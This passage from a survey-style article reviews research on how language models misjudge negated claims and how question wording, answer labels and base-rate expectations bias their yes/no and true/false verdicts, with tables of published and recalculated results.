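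Other researchers have negated passages or instructions instead. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) describes a test that negates part of a passage so that the correct answer to a question about it is reversed. BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, were much less accurate on the negated passages. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) describes a test that negates the instruction, for example by asking for the incorrect answer to a question.

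NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an inserted negation, became a well-known example of inverse scaling, in which larger models score worse than smaller ones. A simple explanation is that models disregard "not" and answer the original question. Larger models know that answer more often, so they get the negated question wrong more often, while small models that have to guess get some right by luck. The drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean that larger models understand "not" less well.

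García-Ferrero and colleagues did ask for verdicts on all four kinds of claim. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, correctly judged 83.1% of true affirmative sentences, 78.0% of false affirmative ones and 85.1% of false negated ones, but only 2.6% of true negated ones. Flan-T5-xxl showed the same strong negation-cue effect.

Most of the true negated sentences contain a randomly chosen word, as in "Bills are never part of human bodies", so a model might have called them false because they are odd. The sentences about antonyms make this unlikely. "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context" is true and contains no random word, yet Flan-T5-xxl was right on only 22–26% of such sentences, compared with 98% of false negated sentences about synonyms. Errors in the answer key can't explain the gap either, because two native English speakers judged a sample of 220 sentences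 and each agreed with the key about 90% of the time.

### Separating ignorance from negation blindness

A model may get a negated question wrong because it lacks the relevant fact, so Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, asked every question with and without a negation. They call it negation blindness when a model answers the plain question correctly and gives the same answer to the negated one. For example, they gave Mistral-7B a passage about Jimi Hendrix and asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. It answered "Jimi Hendrix", as it had to the plain question.

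Kim and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and put them in four formats: yes or no, multiple choice, fill in the blank and free response. They included a passage with the relevant information in each prompt and tested four models on 3,256 examples each.

Their score divides the number of blind cases by the number of all questions, including those the model got wrong even without a negation. A model can therefore get a better score by answering fewer plain questions correctly. Dividing the score by the share of plain questions the model answered correctly removes this advantage. The table shows the result, which is the percentage of correct answers that stayed the same after the negation.

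| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Filling a blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 71 | 57 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 70 | 51 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 | 35 | 60 | 31 |

The correction changes one of the study's conclusions. By the original score, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least blind model on yes-or-no questions, at 30.9% against Mistral's 31.7%. But it answered only 76% of the plain questions correctly, compared with Mistral's 91%, and Mistral does better once this difference is taken into account.

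Results also depend heavily on the question format. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worst of the four models on yes-or-no questions but best on multiple choice and free answers, so no single score describes how well it handles negation. On multiple choice, all four models did worse than random guessing. Each question had four options, and only one correctly answered the plain question, so the other three were all correct when the question was negated. Guessing would therefore be right 75% of the time, but no model reached 65%, and Llama got 31%. The models must have picked the option that the negation ruled out more often than they would have by chance.

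Only the yes-or-no format requires the model to judge whether a claim is true. The negated version of "Is Beijing the capital of China?" was "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", braces included, where "{not Beijing}" means anything other than Beijing. This wording avoids the ambiguity of a "yes" in reply to "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", but it is unusual English, which may have caused some of the errors.

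The published figures also imply that the models contradicted themselves, giving both versions the same answer, on 38% of the pairs for Mistral, 43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 49% for Llama and 57% for Claude. For each model, most of the contradictions were a "yes" to both versions.

The questions were all made from true facts, so every affirmative claim is true and every negated claim is false. As with the albatross, a model that answers "yes" to both versions could be showing either endorsement bias or negation insensitivity. The test would also miss the error that Vicuna and Flan-T5-xxl made most often, because a model that rejects every negated claim gets all the negated questions right.

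Kim and colleagues found more negation blindness when the answer was popular, as measured by its Wikipedia page views. For Llama, the difference between the least and most popular quarters was 31 percentage points. Larger models did better, with lower original scores. On multiple choice, the score fell by 37 points between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For free answers, it fell from 46.9% to 38.2% between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5. The inverse scaling of the NeQA era does not appear in these results, although the largest models still made many errors.

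### Commercial models of 2026 still repeat the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They took questions from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This gave 105,048 examples, half of which they kept for the final test. They then counted how often each model changed its answer when a question was negated, using only questions it had originally answered correctly.

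Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. The last column gives every model's average on those four, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Answers changed, all benchmarks it took (%) | Answers changed, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4 | 45.5 |
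| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6 | 56.5 |

The models repeated between 37% and 71% of their correct answers after a negation that should have ruled those answers out. The commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had no clear advantage, and on text Luna changed its answer less often than OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better.

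These models sometimes respond to "not". When they changed an answer, the new one belonged to the right category 87–98% of the time, such as another city in place of Madrid. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been confident in it, which fits Kim and colleagues' result for popular facts. Models also tended to give certain answers under negation, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was one of these. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures to a mechanism inside the network that suppresses the original answer without using it to work out what to exclude.

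A chat assistant that still answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may be insensitive to negation. It may also be treating the "not" as a slip and answering the question the user probably meant, since few people would ever ask the negated version. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation. The link with confidence fits both explanations, because a question looks more like a slip when its plain version has an obvious answer.

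A true-or-false question would leave less room for such guesses. Yoon and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 whether "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true, and their results don't show how either model would answer. Neither their test nor Kim and colleagues' test covers true and false claims in both affirmative and negated form. García-Ferrero and colleagues' test did, but it used open models from 2023 and earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to a frontier model of 2026.

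### Contradictions in fact-checking

The albatross example, in which LLaMA-2 70B accepted both a claim and its negation, is a single case, but García-Ferrero and colleagues found the same behaviour on a large scale. LLaMA-65B accepted nearly all the true affirmative sentences in their data and also 96.9% of the false negated ones built from the same facts. Their coherence score requires a model to give opposite answers to the affirmative and negated sentences about a fact, whether or not the answers are correct. On the sentences without random words, LLaMA-65B scored 0.0%, Vicuna-13B 8.8% and Flan-T5-xxl 46.4%. These scores exaggerate how often a single pair fails, because each fact can appear in up to 27 kinds of sentence and one inconsistent answer makes the whole set count as incoherent.

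Consistency results depend on what counts as a negation. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) negates a fact by replacing its object, much like changing "The Sun is a star" to "The Sun is a planet". Both sentences are affirmative, so the comparison can detect endorsement bias but not negation insensitivity.

*Thunder-NUBench*, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests negation another way, by asking models to tell a sentence's real negation from alternatives that only look similar. According to the summary in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), models often react to surface cues and fail to reverse the conditions under which the sentence is true. This supports the verdict results, though recognising a negation and judging whether it is true are different skills.

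### What people do differently

People also find negated sentences hard, but they usually still reach the right answer and just take longer. Peter Wason showed around 1960 that people are slower to judge negated sentences than affirmative ones. In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase had people compare sentences such as "The star isn't above the plus" with simple pictures. They explained the response times as a series of steps, each of which adds time. The reader represents the arrangement that the sentence denies, compares it with the picture and then reverses the result.

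Yoon and colleagues cite later research to the same effect, in which people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. In the models they tested, however, confidence in the original answer made errors more likely, even though knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should help a model decide which cities aren't. A model that has to give its verdict in a single word also can't do extra computation to handle "not" in a difficult sentence, as it could by writing out some reasoning first.

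### Warnings, reasoning and debate

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tested four short prompt additions on the roughly 90,000 sentences in the test portion of García-Ferrero and colleagues' data. Two were warnings about negation, and two told the model it was an expert on the subject. The models were small and open, with up to 14 billion parameters, and were run in compressed form.

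The models still did poorly on true negated sentences. Qwen2.5-14B was right on only 19.3% of the negated sentences with a random word, nearly all of which are true. A warning to watch for words like "not" and "never" raised this to 30.0%, but accuracy over all sentences fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.3%, so the model must have done worse on other sentences. Granite 3.0 2B, a small IBM model, gained more from the warning. Its accuracy rose from 7.2% to 32.4% on those negated sentences and from 57.8% to 60.3% overall.

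Even the larger gain may not mean that the model handles negation better. A warning could make a model more willing to call any negated sentence true, which would raise its score on the true ones and lower it on the false ones. The small overall gains suggest that this happened to some extent. With the warning, both models still rejected about two thirds or more of the negated sentences with a random word.

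Asking models to reason in writing has helped more, but unevenly. When Kim and colleagues had their four models reason step by step, the original negation-blindness score, averaged over the formats, fell for all of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest drop, from 40.8% to 29.0%. Most of that drop came from fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. On yes-or-no questions, its score fell only from 49.7% to 47.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 30.9% to 35.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the intermediate steps carry over into the answer.

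Training a model to reason at length had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of careful reasoning and then asked it for free-form answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 80.6% on negated questions and fell from 88.8% to 86.0% on plain ones. Among the plain questions it answered correctly, the share of repeated answers dropped from 53% to 20%. This is encouraging for current reasoning models, but the experiment used one small model and open questions, so it doesn't show how such training would change verdicts on all four kinds of claim.

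A debate among GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced the score on yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, to 6.5%, compared with 30.9% for the best single model. A majority vote among the same models gave 37.9%, because voting can't correct an error that most of the models share. However, the debate score would also fall if debating made the models more likely to answer "no" to everything.

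Examples in the prompt raise a similar problem. With eight worked examples, Llama's score on yes-or-no questions was 10.5 points higher when all the examples were plain questions than when all were negated. But plain questions built from true facts all have the answer "yes", so the examples may have taught the model to say "yes" rather than to overlook the word "not".

### Fine-tuning on negated sentences

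Further training can remove nearly all the errors on a particular benchmark. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 268,505 of their sentences and tested it on facts that were not in the training set. Its accuracy on true negated sentences rose from 2.6% to 97.2%, and its overall accuracy of 95.7% was higher than the human judges' agreement with the answer key.

They then varied the training data to find out what the model had learned. Vicuna trained only on affirmative sentences got 95.7% of affirmative sentences right but only 6–7% of negated ones. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the model was almost always giving the verdict it would give if "not" were absent, which is negation insensitivity. When trained only on negated sentences, it got about 96% of those right but only 4.5% of affirmative ones. In both cases, the model learned to link word pairs to verdicts and applied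 those links whether or not the sentence was negated.

Training on affirmative sentences and one kind of negation sometimes helped models with other kinds. Sub-clausal negation affects only part of a clause, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context", while clausal negation affects the whole clause, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". A model trained on affirmative and sub-clausal examples scored at least 95% on every type. One trained on affirmative and clausal examples got only 34.6% of the sub-clausal sentences right, so learning "not" doesn't guarantee that a model can handle "in no context". Training on sentences about one relation, such as synonymy, also didn't transfer to all the others.

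Yoon and colleagues based a training method on the link between confidence and repetition. The method requires a larger change in the model's preferences when the model was more confident in its original answer. They report that models trained this way repeat fewer answers and lose less of their general abilities than models trained with standard fine-tuning.

### Enforcing consistency from outside

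A separate program can also remove contradictions after the model has answered. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores the model's earlier answers. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a solver then looks for answers that clash and flips some of them. It solves a weighted MaxSAT problem, which means labeling answers true or false so as to satisfy as much as possible of a list of weighted requirements. Some requirements reflect the model's confidence in each answer, and others are logical constraints between answers. BeliefBank also gives the model relevant stored answers as context for new questions.

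BeliefBank needs its constraints in advance. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates them with a second model that predicts whether one statement supports or contradicts another. A solver then chooses the combination of answers that best fits both the first model's confidence and the second model's predictions. If the second model handles negation badly, the constraints may be wrong.

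Such a solver can get all four verdicts right in the invented example from the previous section. The model there gave "The Sun is a star" a probability of 0.90 and "The Sun is not a star" 0.60, so on its own it would accept both. If the solver must accept exactly one and treats the two probabilities as independent, accepting the affirmative claim and rejecting the negated one scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, while the opposite choice scores 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The solver therefore accepts the true claim. For the planet sentences, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80, it accepts "The Sun is not a planet" by 0.40 to 0.10.

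This works because the solver always accepts whichever of the two claims has the higher logit. Endorsement bias (b0) raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the choice. The same is true of negation insensitivity (bTN), which gives a claim and its negation the same push because they share a proposition. The differences that remain, affirmative minus negated, are:

- 2(bN + bT) when the proposition holds, which should be positive
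- 2(bN − bT) when it doesn't, which should be negative

Both choices are correct exactly when bT is larger than the absolute value of bN. The solver can therefore cancel endorsement bias and negation insensitivity, but not a strong negation-cue effect. For a model like Flan-T5-xxl, where bT and bN are about equal, the second difference is close to zero, so the solver has almost no basis for choosing between "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is not a planet".

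*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies a related method to questions about whether a hypothesis follows from given premises, where the answer can also be "unknown". If the hypothesis is true, its negation must be false, and if the premises leave the hypothesis undecided, they leave its negation undecided too. The method queries the model about both and uses further questions to resolve mismatches. It improved both language models in the study, mainly by recovering definite answers where a model had first answered "unknown". It needs more care when the premises do leave the hypothesis undecided, because "unknown" is then the right answer.

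None of these methods can supply a fact that the model lacks. Adding related claims may correct an error if the model is right about most of them, but if it is wrong about most, the solver can also overturn its correct answers.

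## How the question and the answer labels shift the verdict

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. As a result, "Is the weather good?" can get a different result from "Is the weather good or bad?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. One proposed explanation is that people are reluctant to contradict a questionnaire that seems authoritative. Guides to survey design therefore advise against yes/no and agree/disagree questions.

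Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the same habit. A researcher can test this by keeping the claim the same and changing only the question, for example from "Is this claim true?" to the negated question "Is this claim false?". This can expose a different tendency from endorsement bias. For the claim "The Sun is a planet", a model that tends to endorse the claim answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, while a model that tends to answer "yes" to any question answers "yes" to both. A test with only the first question can't distinguish the two models.

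### Three meanings of "no"

Suppose a prompt reads "Is this claim true? Answer yes or no", and a model answers "no" to nearly every claim. The model might tend to reject whatever a question proposes, to produce the word "no", or to pick the last option.

Huang separates these by running every combination of question and printed order. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Each probability in the table is the chance that the model's answer amounts to the verdict "true".

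| Printed order | "Is it true?" answered "yes" | "Is it false?" answered "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| No, then yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

A consistent model would have a difference of zero in both rows. Here both differences are negative, so the model leans towards "no". Adding them and halving the result gives the effect of the word, −0.20, because that effect stays the same when the order changes. Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result gives the effect of position, −0.10, where the minus sign means the model favours the option printed last. A researcher who reversed the question but kept the usual order would have obtained only the sum of the two effects, −0.30.

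The average of all four probabilities, 0.75, estimates the verdict. This averaging, called symmetrisation, works because each pull raises some of the four probabilities and lowers others. If the pulls add to the log-odds, averaging probabilities moves the estimate somewhat towards one half, but can't move it to the wrong side of one half. Symmetrising the question doesn't remove endorsement bias, because a model that accepts a false claim due to that bias gives the same wrong verdict in all four cells.

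The word effect still mixes a preference for the word "yes" or "no" with a preference for accepting or rejecting what the question proposes, since "no" always rejects it. Using neutral letters as answer labels removes the first preference and leaves the second, which Huang calls verdict attachment. This comes closest to what survey researchers mean by acquiescence.

### Five ways to ask about a legal text

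In 2024 Tjuatja and colleagues looked for acquiescence in models and found no consistent pattern. Braun suspected that their wording had added noise. They had made yes/no questions by inserting phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" to such a question can be hard to interpret. Braun's own experiment used nine two-way classification tasks on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some of the tasks need little law, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Five models answered each item in five phrasings:

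- neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "Valid" and "Void"
- yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

On the English tasks, models rejected the first option more often when the neutral question was changed to a yes/no question. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral Small 24B. It was 29–187% for the agreement question and 21–148% for "Don't you agree". Human acquiescence is a bias in the opposite direction, towards agreeing. Braun reports that four of the five models also answered "no" more often to the disagreement question, where "no" means accepting the first option. He concludes that models are biased towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

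The published counts don't support the last step. For the disagreement question, "no" accepts the first option, but the percentages compare the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral choices of the second option. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,390 times, which is 190% more than its 479 neutral choices of the second option but 52% fewer than its 2,915 neutral choices of the first. Compared with neutral choices of the first option, "no" was less common for all five models. The table, calculated from the English counts, puts the answers on a common scale.

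| Model | Chose the first option, neutral (%) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" (%) | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 67 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 75 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 38 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 57 |

If a model agrees with 67% of the statements, it should disagree with the other 33%, so the last two columns should add up to 100. For the first four models they add up to between 120 and 130, so these models lean towards "yes". GPT-4o is close to balanced. The prompts Braun quotes all print "yes" before "no", so the lean could come from the word "yes", its position or acquiescence.

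All five models accept the first option less often when the question is about agreeing or disagreeing with it. Averaged over the two questions, Llama 3.1 8B accepts it 54% of the time, compared with 86% in the neutral format, and the other models' rates drop by 20 to 48 percentage points. The models may be biased toward rejecting an option when it is the only one presented for approval. The neutral format could also have inflated acceptance by always naming that option first. Braun didn't try the options in the other order, so both explanations remain possible.

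The results for German and Polish showed no clear pattern. With the yes/no question, rejections by Llama 3.1 8B rose by 132% in German and fell by 29% in Polish, while GPT-4o's fell by 24% in German and rose by 21% in Polish. Each language other than English had only one task, and each phrasing had only one prompt, so these differences may have little to do with the languages.

A bias in the answers can also improve accuracy. On a task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral accepted too many statements under the neutral wording, and prompts that shifted it towards rejection corrected some of those errors. On a task about non-compete clauses, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted almost no statements, and the same shift made it less accurate. A reader who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the yes/no wording is good for one model and bad for the other.

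### Model judges and reversed criteria

Developers often use one model to grade the output of another, so the wording of the grading question matters. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such judges pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" The judges reasoned in writing before they answered. The four tasks covered the truthfulness of answers, the toxicity of comments, the grammar of sentences, and whether responses might help someone with a prohibited goal.

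Every judge contradicted itself on some pairs. The average contradiction rate over the four tasks ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were generally more consistent, but the task could matter more than model size. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar pairs and 70.9% of the toxicity pairs.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how often each judge answered "yes" across both framings. The four Llama models leaned towards agreement by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and the four OpenAI models leaned towards rejection by 0.6 to 1.4. The Qwen models ranged from 18.2 points towards rejection to 2.2 towards agreement. The consistency within the Llama and OpenAI families is interesting, but most of the leans are small.

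The lean and the contradictions measure different things, because a judge can contradict itself by saying "yes" to both questions or "no" to both, and these two errors offset each other in the overall share of "yes". Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two thirds of the pairs but had a lean of only 0.2 points. If a score of zero means an even split, as it appears to, the two errors must have been almost equally common. Negation insensitivity would produce this result, since a judge that overlooks "non-" answers "yes" twice about a toxic comment and "no" twice about a harmless one. Guessing would also leave no lean, but it would produce contradictions on only half the pairs, and this model contradicted itself on 91.6% of the grammar pairs.

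GPT-5 rarely contradicted itself, but on the same assumption, about four in five of its contradictions were a "no" to both questions. The small Llama model contradicted itself often, with a balanced split between "no" to both and "yes" to both.

After subtracting each judge's general tendency, Hwang and colleagues found that judges leaned toward agreement on questions about grammar and toxicity, and toward rejection on questions about truthfulness and prohibited goals. A judge's lean on one task therefore does not reliably predict its lean on another.

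### What lies behind "no" to both sides of a dilemma

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported a strong yes–no bias in moral dilemmas. According to Huang, they asked models about a course of action and, in a separate prompt, about its opposite. The models gave the same answer to both far more often than one would expect from people's sensitivity to framing.

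Huang's own data show that the effect exists. With questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off answered "no" to both versions 86 percentage points more often than "yes" to both. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 58 points. The dispute is over whether answering "no" to both reflects a moral inclination against whatever the question proposes or comes from the answer format.

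For these two Claude models, the crossed design suggests that the answer format is responsible. When Huang changed only "approve" to "oppose", Sonnet 4.5 had a contrast of −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" to everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. Haiku 4.5 had a contrast of −0.74, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from the position. When the answers were labelled with neutral letters, neither model had a detectable preference for the affirmative or negative answer. The Sonnet figures should be treated with some caution because many of its replies did not fit the required format. Fewer than half of its planned sets of yes/no answers were complete, and its result with neutral letters is based on only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

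Several other models showed the opposite pattern: the word had little effect on them, but they clearly preferred the affirmative answer. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest preference, the +0.42 mentioned earlier. Its preference also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numerals or other symbols, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42 depending on the labels and the amount of reasoning. Sonnet 5's preference was +0.26 with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4 mini's was +0.22.

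Luna's result depended on how the question was reversed. Huang repeated the experiment with full rewrites, which ask about the alternative course of action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's preference for the affirmative answer then shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from almost nothing (−0.03) to −0.29. For the two Claude models, the rewrites made the pull of the word stronger. The finding about the Claude models therefore held under both methods, but Luna's hidden preference may be specific to the verbs "approve" and "oppose", which are perhaps not exact opposites, since a person can do neither.

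Cheung and colleagues were right that the answers shift. Huang's results undermine the reading of that shift as a moral trait, at least for the models that shifted most. Huang tested no people, so the results don't affect the comparison with people.

The pulls also matter more for some dilemmas than for others. Huang models the probability of an answer as

*p* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance on a dilemma as measured with rating scales, *m* is the size of the pull and *s* is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. The sign in front of *m* depends on whether the pull favours that answer. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two versions of the question give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Where the model leans clearly one way (θ = 0.8), they give 0.99 and 0.95. The same pull changes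 many answers in the first case and hardly any in the second.

A small average shift can therefore have two causes. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed no detectable pull, which is fairly strong evidence that it has little. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average shift, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests two sizeable pulls in opposite directions. If factual claims behave the same way, a test that uses only facts the model is sure about will find no effect of the question, and the effect will appear on doubtful claims, where people most need a verdict.

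Reasoning before the answer usually reduced the largest effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero with a reasoning budget. But reasoning didn't reduce all the components equally. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. Luna's overall contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of reasoning, while its preference for the affirmative answer fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Reversing only the question would therefore have suggested that reasoning made no difference to Luna.

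Huang also removed the answer options, let the models state a decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. For the typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the rating-scale stance and equally well with the symmetrised yes/no answers. Symmetrisation therefore seems to recover much the same judgment that a model gives without answer options. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because moral dilemmas have no answer key.

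### Rejecting true statements

The studies discussed so far varied the wording of the question. Others kept the question fixed and compared errors on true and false claims. This comparison can reveal a bias toward rejecting claims, but it can't show whether the bias comes from the verdict itself, the word used for it or the position of that word.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, described what they call the false-negative problem. They gave models a background text and a statement to judge against it. The statements came in pairs built from yes/no questions, with one giving the answer as "yes" and the other as "no". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, and both depend on the same knowledge. When the question was whether quartz could still be useful to people in a world without plants or oxygen, ChatGPT called both statements false.

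Among replies that gave a verdict, Mistral 7B wrongly rejected 57% of the true statements and wrongly accepted 27% of the false ones. The figures were 47% and 22% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 26% and 18% for GPT-4. The models also tended to be more confident when they wrongly answered "false" than when they wrongly answered "true".

Song and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having each model first rewrite the background text and the statement. They report fewer false negatives for Mistral and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's error rate on true statements fell from 47% to 38%. Mistral's apparent improvement came from refusing to answer more often. Among the statements it judged, its error rate rose slightly, to 59%. GPT-4's error rate rose from 26% to 45%, partly because its rewriting step sometimes returned nothing useful.

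These models are old, but Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, found a stronger version of the problem in GPT-5.2. They took 235 statements from articles on theoretical syntax, treated them as true, and paired each with a false counterpart. For example, they replaced "absolutive" with "ergative" in "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject". GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the false statements but also 48% of the true ones.

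The wording of the claims doesn't seem to be the cause. When the false statements were simple negations made with "not", the model rejected 89% of them, about the same as before. Simple text classifiers trained on the wording of the statements did no better than chance, though they had only 88 statements to learn from. The answer key is more suspect, because a claim from a published article may depend on a theory that other linguists reject, and a careful reader might call such a claim false.

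Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the asymmetry more to caution than to a lack of knowledge. Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much each contributes. GPT-5.2 accepted 52% of true statements (its hit rate) and 8% of false ones (its false-alarm rate), which gives a sensitivity *d′* of 1.48. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would judge about 77% of both true and false statements correctly, and so reject 23% of the true ones instead of 48%. By this estimate, limited knowledge and a strict threshold each account for roughly half of the true statements it rejected.

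Two further experiments fit this account. When the model judged the statements in lists of ten, it accepted 69% of the true ones and 19% of the false ones. Its sensitivity barely changed, at 1.36, while its criterion fell from 0.69 to 0.20, so it mainly became more willing to say "true". Unlike the other prompt, the list prompt also told the model to allow for different theoretical frameworks, and this instruction may have mattered more than the list.

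In the other experiment, the model saw a true statement beside its false counterpart and had to pick the more accurate one. It chose correctly in 81% of pairs when the true statement came first and 78% when it came second. Both rates are higher than its 72% accuracy on single statements, as expected, because comparing two statements requires no threshold for calling one true. A sensitivity of 1.48 predicts 85% correct in such pairs, so the result gives no sign of additional knowledge.

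### Believing what people write

Research on whether models can detect lies has mostly found the opposite tendency. Psychologists call people's habit of assuming that others are honest "truth bias". Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested models for it by asking whether the writer of each of 200 hotel reviews was lying. Half of the reviews were written to deceive.

With a neutral prompt, all six models in the main comparison judged more than half of the reviews truthful. GPT-4.1 did so for 94.5% and DeepSeek's R1 for 92.5%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's o3. Averaged over three prompts, the models trained to reason at length called 59% of the reviews truthful and the others 71%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a default assumption of honesty. DeepSeek's models were an exception, since the reasoning model R1 judged more reviews truthful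 than the non-reasoning V3 did under every prompt.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some models. When it began by warning that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", the share of texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged truthful fell from 66.5% to 29%, turning a clear truth bias into a clear bias towards suspicion. GPT-4.1's share hardly changed, at 93%. Barkett and colleagues link truth bias to sycophancy, but the prompts included no user opinion for a model to agree with.

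### Why the biases point in opposite directions

Some of these results are far apart when placed on the same scale. As before, a negative criterion *c* means a bias towards "true" or, for the reviews, "truthful". The values are calculated from the published error rates.

| Source and task | Model and prompt | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, statements about a given text | Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.39 |
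| | GPT-4 | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| Catalán Gris and Gerdes, claims about syntax | GPT-5.2, one at a time | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-5.2, lists of ten | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Barkett and colleagues, hotel reviews | GPT-4.1, neutral prompt | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neutral prompt | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warned of deception | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Expectations about base rates could account for much of this. A judge who wants to make as few errors as possible should be readier to say "true" when most claims are true. If π is the share of true claims, the best criterion is

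*c* = ln((1 − π)/π)/*d′*

Solving for π gives the share of true claims at which a model's criterion would have been ideal. It is 87% for GPT-4.1 and 27% for GPT-5.2 judging one claim at a time. Both are wrong for these tests, where half the items were true, but neither is absurd, since most hotel reviews are presumably honest and people who ask a fact-checker about a claim often have reason to doubt it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure drops from 64% to 42% after the warning.

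Barkett and colleagues partly tested this explanation by telling the models that half of the reviews were deceptive. All six models then called fewer reviews truthful than under the neutral prompt. The drop was 24 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only one point for o3. That prompt also changed the wording in other ways, whereas the experiment on AI-written texts described earlier changed only the stated share and so gives clearer support.

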